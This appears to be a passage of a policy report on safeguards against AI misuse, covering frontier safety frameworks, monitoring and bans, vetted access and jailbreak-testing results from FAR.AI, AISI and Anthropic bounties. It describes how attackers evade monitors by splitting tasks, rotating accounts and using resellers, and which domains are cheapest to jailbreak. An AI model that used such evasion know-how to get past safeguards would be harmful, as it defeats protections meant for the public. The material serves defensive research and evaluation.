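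Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as of September 2025, sets "critical capability levels". The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for people with low to medium resources, roughly the same attackers as in Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. Before general release of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and one of its governance bodies must approve it. That body therefore decides how robust the safeguards must be.

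Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, from February 2025, bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If it would, and Meta can't reduce the risk, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly without enabling the outcome, Meta keeps it internal until it has reduced the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a model no longer meets the first threshold once another company's model can do the same thing. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 has the opposite fault, because a model still meets the threshold even if a safeguard can no longer keep the ability from anyone. A developer needs both a fixed comparison to recognise that an ability is dangerous and a current one to work out what a safeguard would prevent.

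xAI gave an actual number. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 allowed it to deploy a model that answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This is easy to check and much too weak for the worst harms. If a model answers 5% of such queries and tries are independent, an attacker needs only 14 for an even chance of an answer. The number would say more if it came with a stated attacker and a limit on tries, as in "no more than 1% of novices working for a month". As a share of queries, it mostly measures average-case refusal.

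### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

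The law lets developers decide most of what their frameworks contain, and it doesn't specify a refusal rate, a test or which attackers safeguards must withstand. A company is legally safer if it meets a modest published standard than if it misses an ambitious one, which gives companies a reason to be vague. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators, so it is unclear how far the law would hold them to the thresholds in their better-known policies.

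A company's safety policy can differ a good deal from the document that sets out how it complies with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a single incident as a systemic risk if it could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. This would include an attack that kills 200 people, which is too small for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It also covers harmful manipulation, which isn't among the three fields that OpenAI tracks in the *Preparedness Framework*.

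The EU comes closest to legally requiring robustness. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can sign a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The code asks signatories for safety measures that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking and retraining. A company that tested only ordinary prompts would have trouble showing that it had followed the code. But signatories define their own risk levels and decide which risks they accept, so they also largely decide what "sufficiently" means.

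The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as employees. These evaluators could check whether a company follows its own policy, but they could not check whether it meets an acceptable success rate if the policy doesn't set one.

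Both leading companies want more law. OpenAI supports mandatory national rules based on what models can do, as well as a California bill, AB 1864, on safeguards against biological threats that AI makes possible. Amodei proposes legislation built on five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
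- control over the pace of frontier development

A legislature could make any of these proposals much more useful by requiring developers to state, for each dangerous ability, which attacker they tested against and what success rate they would accept for that attacker. Outsiders could then compare companies, and an auditor could find that a safeguard had failed. The legislature wouldn't have to choose that rate itself.

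SB 53 currently leaves almost every decision about robustness to the developer. The company policies set a reasonable minimum for biology, which is that people with basic training can't reliably get past the safeguards, even if nobody can prove that the model would help them. The policies give much less guidance on well-funded teams, and in those described here, no company firmly promises to stop such teams.

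### Misuse by the people who control the model

Some people inside the company can bypass the refusals and classifiers that restrict users. Staff often have internal tools with fewer restrictions, and a few can retrain the model or switch off a classifier. Preventing every user jailbreak would not protect against misuse by these staff.

ASL-3 security does not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic excluded them in May 2025, the month it activated the standard. Until then it had excluded only very sophisticated insiders working for a state. The company reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. It also reasoned that few employees were capable of stealing the model, so they added little to the risk.

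This is an argument that the number of attempts in the formula for expected harm is low for insiders. It is strong when the danger comes from one malicious person in a million, because a company with a few thousand employees probably has none. It is much weaker when a single person could do enormous damage, or when ambition is a stronger motive than malice. A chief executive who wanted to misuse a company's technology used to need the help of hundreds of researchers and engineers, any of whom could refuse or tell someone. A model that could replace them all would remove that obstacle.

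For models that can automate research, Anthropic therefore recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access be unable to get significant help towards a catastrophe. Developers would need rules for internal use, with monitoring and divided access strong enough to keep employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from evading them. This is one of the recommendations that Anthropic doesn't promise to meet alone.

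The company does plan to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also lets employees report breaches of the policy anonymously and shares its complete risk reports with at least 200 of them. These measures make secret misuse harder, but they are weaker against the company's leaders, since the chief executive is one of the two people who approve the risk reports and might be able to influence what the logs record or who reads them.

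The law does little to fill this gap. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which helps if someone notices the misuse and is willing to report it. But its provisions on a company's internal use of its own models focus on the risk that a model escapes oversight, so they don't address a malicious executive using a model that follows orders.

Security engineers usually guard against powerful insiders by requiring several people to approve a dangerous action. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3 included this requirement for access to the model's weights, and a developer could also apply it to switching off a classifier or training a version without refusals. This works only if the approvers can say no to the person asking. When the request comes from a chief executive, at least one approver should answer to the board or to an outside evaluator.

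## Monitoring, bans and vetted access as substitutes for a robust model

Under Anthropic's policy, a developer can guard against known weapons by blocking dangerous answers or by detecting misuse quickly and acting on it. A company whose model can't resist jailbreaks might therefore try to catch users who jailbreak it. This works only for models that run on servers the company controls, which rules out open-weight models.

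### O'Gara and Greenblatt

When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were leading models, the researcher Aidan O'Gara argued that adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack) could prevent catastrophic misuse and deserved much more research. He expected models to become useful to bioterrorists within a few years, and people could already jailbreak all the leading ones. Thousands of papers over a decade had produced few lasting defences. O'Gara still thought progress was possible, and noted that a partial defence stops attackers with little skill. He also wanted companies to use other protections, such as removing dangerous training data.

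Ryan Greenblatt agreed with nearly all of this, but thought companies could manage without making their models robust. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, he argues that models no harder to jailbreak than GPT-4 or Claude 2 would be good enough, because a catastrophic project takes many requests and the company has to catch only one of them to ban the user and alert the FBI.

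For biology, Greenblatt would first remove virology and related subjects from the main model's training data. Biologists who needed them would use a separate model on stricter terms:

- Users prove their identity, for example with a passport, and pay perhaps five times the usual price.
- Several different automated monitors check requests and answers. Some see only part of the exchange, so a prompt that fools one may not fool another.
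- Specialists read the most suspicious requests, perhaps 1% of the total.
- The company bans anyone it catches seeking a weapon or trying to jailbreak the model, and may sue them.

Monitors can miss most harmful requests and still catch the user. Suppose a project takes 100 requests, and the monitors have a 5% chance of catching each one, independently of the others, while sending 0.1% of harmless requests to human reviewers. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the company catches the user 99.4% of the time.

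That result depends heavily on the number of requests. The same monitors catch a user who needs ten requests only 40% of the time, and a user who needs one only 5% of the time. Greenblatt assumes that a bioterrorist would need hundreds or thousands, but he isn't a biosecurity expert and admits that his conclusion might depend on this assumption. He is probably right about novices, but a trained biologist stuck on one problem might need far fewer.

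The calculation also counts each request as an independent chance to catch the user, but a disguise that gets past the monitors once will often work again. Greenblatt hopes that the company will ban users before they have time to perfect a disguise. To check, he would hire biologists and jailbreaking experts, explain the system's general design to them and let them practise on a copy built from open models. The plan passes if they are almost certain to be caught by the time they have made about 50 varied dangerous requests.

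A large number of attackers would be another problem. If 200 people try, each with a 0.6% chance of escaping detection, the chance that at least one escapes is 70%. Greenblatt would therefore close the service or tighten its monitoring once the FBI had more than three open investigations. This works well if attackers come one at a time, because the chance that any of the first four escapes is only about 2%. It would not help against many attackers who started at once.

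O'Gara replied that attackers can fool monitors too, and that weak monitors make the plan costlier or less effective. Having people read everything would cost about $6.25 a month for each user of a $20 subscription, even at wages of $5 an hour. But he thought Claude 2 could probably achieve the 5% detection rate. Greenblatt agreed that more robust models and monitors would help considerably, and the two disagreed mainly about how urgently companies needed them.

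### Why cybercrime needs a different plan

A company can't easily remove hacking skills from a model that writes code, and it may not be able to check every user's identity. Greenblatt accepts looser protection against cybercrime. Monitors that are cheap to run would read everything, more expensive ones would read a sample, and people would review perhaps one request in 10,000. If the company's estimate of the total damage rose too high, it would start checking identities.

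He thinks this could be enough because thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model mainly makes their work cheaper. Limiting the damage to less than $100 million might require keeping criminal requests below 100,000, which implies about $1,000 of damage per request.

Greenblatt makes this argument only for models that aren't vastly better than human hackers, and it is weaker for the models of 2026. A single working exploit for a popular browser can do far more than $1,000 of damage. His plan still suits scams and simple malicious scripts, but exploit-writing now needs protection at least as strict as what he proposed for biology.

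### What bans do to a long project

Bans change the earlier arithmetic of repeated attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 20 answers, each try succeeds half the time, and each failed try gets the user banned with probability d. A try can produce the answer (probability 0.5), end in a ban (0.5d), or fail without consequences, in which case the user tries again. The chance of getting one answer before a ban is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5d), and the chance of getting all 20 is

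(0.5/(0.5 + 0.5d))^20.

Without bans, a patient user always finishes. If each failed try has a 5% chance of leading to a ban (d = 5%), the user's chance of finishing falls to 38%, and at d = 30% it falls to 0.5%. Better refusals make bans more effective because users fail more often. If only one try in five succeeds, the chance of finishing at d = 5% drops from 38% to 2.6%.

These figures assume that a ban ends the project. But a user who can keep opening new accounts keeps the answers already collected and carries on, finishing after an average of 20 × d bans. That is one ban at d = 5% and six at d = 30%.

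| Accounts available | Chance of finishing, d = 5% | Chance of finishing, d = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 74% | 3% |
| 5 | 99.5% | 32% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 89% |

Even the stricter system usually fails to stop an attacker who has ten accounts. A developer that relies on bans therefore has to recognise when the same person is using several accounts, or make new accounts hard to get.

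With a universal jailbreak, a user can do as much damage from a single account. If 99% of tries succeed, the user has a 94% chance of finishing even at d = 30%, because there are so few failed tries to ban them for. The monitors then have to catch requests that the model has answered. If every try works, the user still has a 36% chance of finishing when the monitors catch 5% of those requests, but less than a 0.1% chance when they catch 30%. Greenblatt's monitors are also meant to catch answered requests, so his plan can survive a universal jailbreak of the model as long as the same jailbreak doesn't fool the monitors.

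### Misuse spread over many requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well detectors notice a harmful task that someone has divided into innocent-looking questions. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

An ordinary detector that judged one request at a time scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on divided tasks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Brown and colleagues then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and had a detector judge them together. This raised a larger model's score on divided tasks from 0.71 to 0.86, but raised the smaller trained detector's score only from 0.76 to 0.79.

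Users can hide the pattern by mixing harmful requests with many harmless ones. A detector that checks only recent requests soon misses the earlier harmful ones. Storing the most suspicious requests helped, but enough harmless ones still caused far more false alarms.

The detectors in this study are small and old, and a company could afford better ones. Still, a score of 0.86 is too low for automatic bans when very few users are malicious, though it could help decide whose requests a specialist should read. The method also requires tracing every request to one user, and people who expect a ban try to prevent that.

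Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes many cases of misuse, including one in which a weapons group in Yemen divided its work on rocket guidance software across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Classifiers blocked many of the group's requests but not all. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

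Some organisations can easily replace banned accounts. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, then moving to another pool when Anthropic banned them. Alibaba's alleged aim was to get training data rather than weapons, but similar resellers of model access also serve people who do dangerous research.

### Five biology cases

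The threat report describes five cases of biological research that worried Anthropic. It does not name the countries or institutions, and it says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

| Research | User | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Virologists using a platform that resold access to dozens of life scientists; the work was planned for a military institute | A classifier blocked a grant application, which led to an investigation |
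| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher with a credible institution, working with Claude for several weeks | Classifiers on stronger models confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Immune evasion by orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A customer of another reseller, applying for a grant at a state-associated laboratory | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, and classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
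| Cataloguing venom toxins and designing new ones | A researcher in a state-supported programme seeking painkillers and other drugs | Classifiers allowed most of the work |
| Redesigning several toxins | A researcher in a national programme who told Claude to keep progress reports vague | Classifiers allowed most of the work |

Anthropic credits a classifier with starting the investigation only in the chikungunya case. Anthropic connected the orthopoxvirus reseller to a banned network of accounts through shared internet infrastructure, and it banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from countries where it doesn't offer service. The classifiers allowed the toxin work by design, because they are meant to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that classifiers can't reliably identify an expert's intent, and that advanced biology capabilities can be offered safely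 only through trusted-user programmes.

The chikungunya platform regained access within days of the bans, and within weeks its developer was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform was also built to use a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude refused. In a later 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

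Outside experts disagreed about what the cases show. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, calling them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. His description goes well beyond the evidence, since Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

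The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz was more cautious, pointing out that all the pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Nobody can tell from these cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. The scientists may have used hidden accounts to keep their work secret, or only because they wanted the best tools. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, also found the cases consistent with legitimate researchers getting round regional blocks.

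The cases are therefore weak evidence about biological weapons but good evidence about safeguards. Classifiers kept the bird flu researcher away from the stronger models, while bans barely slowed a platform with paying customers. These users had laboratories and institutional support, unlike the small amateur team in Greenblatt's plan. The threat of FBI prosecution would also do little to deter a scientist whose own government funds the work. None of the five used Fable or Mythos, so the cases can't show how well Anthropic's strictest safeguards hold. They also include only users whom Anthropic caught.

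### Vetted access

A company can also vet users before giving them access to a model. The strictest example is Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 by giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries by June.

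Since then, Anthropic has released its strongest models in pairs. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, but it passes requests for exploits or life-science research to a weaker Opus model. Security teams and biologists apply for Mythos 5.1 through separate programmes. Approved biologists get looser safeguards for professional research, but the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for the newest pair.

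This resembles Greenblatt's separate biology service, except that his main model would have known little biology, so a jailbreak would have exposed little. Fable has all of Mythos's knowledge, so a jailbreak could give an unvetted user what the company reserves for vetted scientists. The public version therefore still needs robust safeguards, but the developer can make them stricter because honest specialists can apply for vetted access.

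OpenAI started its own programme in February, which *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes as based on identity and trust. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation and the defensive work they plan, and it doesn't approve everyone. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, because OpenAI relied less on restricting models and more on checking users. But OpenAI moved closer to Glasswing's approach in September with Astra, a more dangerous model. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra's full hacking abilities only to a small group that included the US government and protectors of critical infrastructure.

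Vetting makes accounts scarce, which the calculation with ten accounts showed was necessary, but it can't guarantee that only the approved person uses the account. Criminals described in the threat report stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Vetting also can't predict what an approved person will do later. The US government biodefence researcher whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001 would probably have passed any credential check. Developers should therefore monitor vetted users too, and give each one access only to the capabilities they need for their work.

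### Who is shut out

At launch, Mythos 5.1 was open only to organisations in the United States, though Anthropic was working with the government to admit others. Weber wants to keep such models from scientists in Russia, China and North Korea because he believes those countries are developing biological weapons. If Koblentz is right about the five cases, this ban would also shut out people who study diseases that make their neighbours ill. The restrictions also affect people in permitted countries. Sørensen writes in *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* that Anthropic's limits on biology have frustrated many legitimate researchers, including hobbyists.

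A developer can help some of these people without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and said that Mythos 5 would run inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. The customer gets the repairs but has much less opportunity to ask for an exploit. Biology has no obvious equivalent, because a researcher usually needs the explanation itself.

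### What monitoring costs in privacy

A company can find patterns only across requests it has kept. Anthropic's *Covered Models* therefore requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days on every Fable and Mythos model since June. Automated systems check the stored data. Anthropic staff can't read it by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can look at conversations that the systems flag.

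A patient attacker can spread requests over much longer than a 30-day retention period. If someone spreads 20 dangerous requests evenly over 200 days, any 30-day period contains only three of them. Keeping records longer would reveal more of the requests, but it would also leave more medical, legal and commercial secrets for a thief or a court to obtain. Greenblatt proposed addressing the privacy problem by telling users not to expect privacy, much as they wouldn't expect it when emailing a contractor.

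Many businesses can't accept that, and some had agreements for zero data retention, under which the provider discards each exchange after processing it. Anthropic is replacing these agreements with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. The classifiers that check each incoming request stay on in either case.

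Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that warnings under the new system go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them. A bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee has good reason to act on these warnings, but a reseller that profits from hiding its users may ignore them. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to conceal its traffic, and its users were still reaching Claude through such services after the bans. A developer should therefore check a customer as carefully as it would an applicant for looser safeguards before letting that customer hold the monitoring data.

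## Testing whether safeguards hold against the attackers that matter

A developer that reserves some capabilities for vetted users needs to know whether anyone else can reach them with a jailbreak. A refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure this. In July 2026 the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI put 360 dangerous requests to four leading models, ten times each, without trying to jailbreak them. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each gave usable help with one of the 360. When FAR.AI then attacked the two models, it found 18 universal jailbreaks for Gemini by random search and none for Sol.

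Adding known jailbreaks to the fixed set has limited value because developers patch the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. Such a set can also make a product look weaker than it is if it tests only the model's refusals, as OpenAI's 59% figure for Sol did. Scores on single prompts also do not carry over to conversations. Cisco (2026) found that the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro differed by 55 percentage points between single prompts and conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite differed by 35 points in the opposite direction.

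Averages over many topics also hide weak spots. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) ran four families of automated attack on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but their remaining weaknesses were larger than the overall rates suggest.

A more useful test measures how much time, money or skill someone needs to find a bypass that works across a whole domain. The developer can compare the result with the resources of the attacker in its threat model.

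### What a jailbreak costs to find

FAR.AI measured the cost in dollars in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 jailbreak building blocks, mostly adapted from public papers, code and forums, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. The harmful requests included 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber).

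FAR.AI screened the attacks because trying every one on every request would have cost too much. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. Attacks that passed both screens were tried on all 72 requests. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
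|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

About 77% of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. But the expert's advantage was mostly in domains where random search already worked. A low-effort automated search is therefore a good way to find weak domains, although it understates how weak they are.

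The dollar figures are rough. The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on searching divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, and many of those were variations on one idea. An attacker needs only one jailbreak but has to check that it works reliably. Allowing for both, Timm and colleagues estimate $102 to $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, compared with $206 in the fuller estimate. Almost anyone could afford either sum, but both figures apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, which would take skill and time to rebuild.

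### Why biology held up better

Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The announcement says that a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the technical report contradicts this. Even the expert's attacks yielded no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, though they had yielded ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

Separate filters are a likely reason. Gemini's service rejected at least 97% of plainly worded biology requests before the model began to answer, and Grok's rejected more than 80%. Neither service rejected any of the cyber requests at that stage. Both companies seem to have put their strongest protection around biology and to rely mostly on the model's own refusals for hacking.

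The biology result is also less certain than the others. Compared with human judgements, FAR.AI's automated graders missed 33% of real successes in biology but only 11% in cyber, so finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of safety than finding none in cyber. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% threshold. The effect is probably smaller than that, because strong attacks tend to produce full answers that are easy to recognise. FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for explosives, where the graders missed 27% of successes.

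### Why the result is a floor

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which keep adjusting to the target model's responses. These attacks work best against well-defended models, but running them across so many combinations would have cost far too much. The team also tested models only in chat, not as agents, and didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct.

Another reason to treat the $14,000 figure with care is that it mostly reflects how far FAR.AI searched. FAR.AI reports the same lower bound wherever its search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. The search can't distinguish a model that would cost $15,000 to break from one that would cost $15 million. The novice in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* has up to $30,000, about twice the bound, so FAR.AI's test would not be enough to show that a safeguard holds against even that novice.

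FAR.AI has turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found combination of these attacks can reliably get working help in the five domains. Every defence the standard calls for is already used in some company's product, so a model that fails is more vulnerable than it needs to be. This makes the standard useful to a government deciding which models its agencies may buy. It can't settle whether a model is safe enough to release, because passing shows only that the model resists the easiest attacks.

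The ranking will also go out of date. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's index of resistance to common attacks, gives the newer Grok 4.7 High 93.3 points and Claude Fable 5.1 92.3. F5 tests different attacks on different requests, so this doesn't show that Grok has caught up in the domains FAR.AI examined. But Grok's score is a good reason to test the new version before repeating July's conclusion about the old one.

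### How long experts need

The UK's AISI measures how much time, rather than money, its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of an unprotected model. Its December 2025 report compared attacks seeking help with biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart. Breaking the first took 10 minutes because a publicly known attack still worked. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

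That is about forty times the effort, though still only one working day. AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop a similar attack. But reusing a published jailbreak takes only minutes, as it did with the first system, so the time needed to find one matters most when the developer also fixes jailbreaks quickly.

Resistance to jailbreaks can vary as much between types of harm within one model as between different companies' models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the AISI team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Among the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric", and it depends heavily on the attacker and what they already know.

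As with hijacked agents, more capable models aren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, AISI found that a model's score on a science benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort mattered much more, so a company can't assume its next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol, a model in the GPT-5.6 family. But AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's system card for the family. Some kept working throughout long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently without making the model less capable. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the earlier GPT-5.5, while AISI found one in six hours, according to The Decoder.

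The two results are compatible. OpenAI worked to fix AISI's specific findings before Sol launched, and FAR.AI tested Sol after the launch. Unlike real attackers, AISI could also read the exact policy, see which messages the classifiers flagged and follow the reasoning of the system that checks answers. Still, AISI expected to find similar jailbreaks with more work. FAR.AI's result therefore shows that Sol resists ready-made attacks, while AISI's is better evidence of what skilled, persistent people could do.

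### What bounties have shown about classifiers

Anthropic has published the longest record of tests on a single kind of safeguard. Its first *Constitutional Classifiers*, from early 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in the company's tests. VentureBeat reports that nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions in an early bounty with a $15,000 reward.

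Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the bounty programme for the earlier classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. Later testing exposed two broad kinds of attack that those classifiers handled badly. The new version, published in January 2026, checks each answer together with the question that prompted it. A first check of the model's internal activity, which takes little compute, flags exchanges that need a closer look.

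| | First generation | January 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused because of the classifiers | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Universal jailbreaks reported | 1 | 0 in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts |

Testers found one serious weakness in the new version in 198,000 attempts. A person who found that weakness could keep using it until Anthropic fixed it, so the rate of discovery per attempt doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success.

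According to HEAL Security, Anthropic reported that outside bounty testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls below 5% once λT exceeds about 3. Finding none in 1,000 hours is therefore compatible with a rate of one per 330 hours of work, and finding none in 1,700 hours with one per 570. A group of attackers as skilled as the testers could together put in that much time within weeks.

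The testing hours also have to come from people who resemble the attacker. Ten people who each work for 100 hours can build on what they learn, while 500 who each try for two hours will mostly repeat the same obvious ideas. A bounty attracts only people who think the reward is worth the effort, and someone who can sell a jailbreak for more elsewhere won't report it.

Automated attacks may make hours of human effort a poorer guide to how well safeguards hold. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published its new classifiers, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI lists this technique among the adaptive attacks it left out.

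### Matching the test to the attacker

A developer's testers should have at least the skills, tools and time of the attacker it is worried about. The developer also has to decide in advance what the testers must achieve for the safeguard to count as failed, because different attackers need different things from the model.

| Attacker | What testers should have | When the safeguard fails |
|---|---|---|
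| Curious user | Ordinary prompts and a few rewordings | The model often answers |
| Persistent novice | Published jailbreaks, automated tools, several weeks, and accounts that the developer can ban | One method keeps working long enough to finish a project |
| Trained scientist or small team | The same, plus a jailbreaking specialist and a specific problem to solve | They get the few answers they lack |
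| Well-funded group | Adaptive attacks, large computing budgets and months of work | They find bypasses faster than the developer can detect and repair them |

FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak suits the novice, who needs help with nearly everything. It is a poor fit for a trained biologist stuck on one problem, because an attack that works on a tenth of requests is enough if that tenth includes the one the biologist needs answered. The definition can also miss the danger of combining partial jailbreaks. If two unrelated attacks each work on half the requests in a domain, neither counts as universal, but someone who has both could get answers to three-quarters of them.

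Safeguards against cyberattacks are better tested with whole tasks than with questions. OpenAI reasons that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, so it tests whether a jailbreak keeps working throughout a complete task. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by specialised AI chips) to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of hacking tasks.

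With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without the jailbreak. The safeguards cut this to 10.0%, and further repairs cut it to zero. These results are strong evidence about this one attack but little evidence about others, and in the same period AISI's testers were finding new attacks within hours.

Inside information makes testing faster, because testers learn at once which safeguard stopped them. OpenAI gave it to four private testing firms as well as to AISI. But nobody knows how to convert an hour of testing with inside information into the time an outsider would need. A developer could estimate this by running a second team with ordinary accounts. The second team would also show whether monitoring catches people while they are still experimenting. Tests on accounts that can't be banned would miss this.

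### How to read a failed test

When someone reports a bypass, the developer should first establish which safeguards it got past, then check whether the examples came from its model and whether they contain anything not already public. After a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals leaves its separate classifiers running. SecurityWeek reports that the company found some of the researcher's examples did not come from Fable 5, and the rest contained only general information already available to the public. Anthropic was judging its own product, so an outside check would have been more convincing.

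Tests should also measure the quality of a jailbroken model's answers, because some jailbreaks damage the model's reasoning. In Anthropic's tests of its first classifiers, certain attacks cut the model's score on expert science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. But the CyberGym result shows that other attacks do no such damage, and Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that the damage disappears as models improve. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a jailbroken model is too impaired to be dangerous.

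The developer can then compare the money, skill and time the bypass took with its threat model. If an amateur can find a universal jailbreak for $200, the safeguard has failed against almost everybody, and no later result can make up for that until the developer fixes the weakness. A universal jailbreak that took a team of specialists a month may be tolerable if the threat model covers only novices and the developer can fix the weakness before the jailbreak spreads. Even a real bypass can be hard to judge, as the dispute over Amazon's finding on Fable 5 showed.

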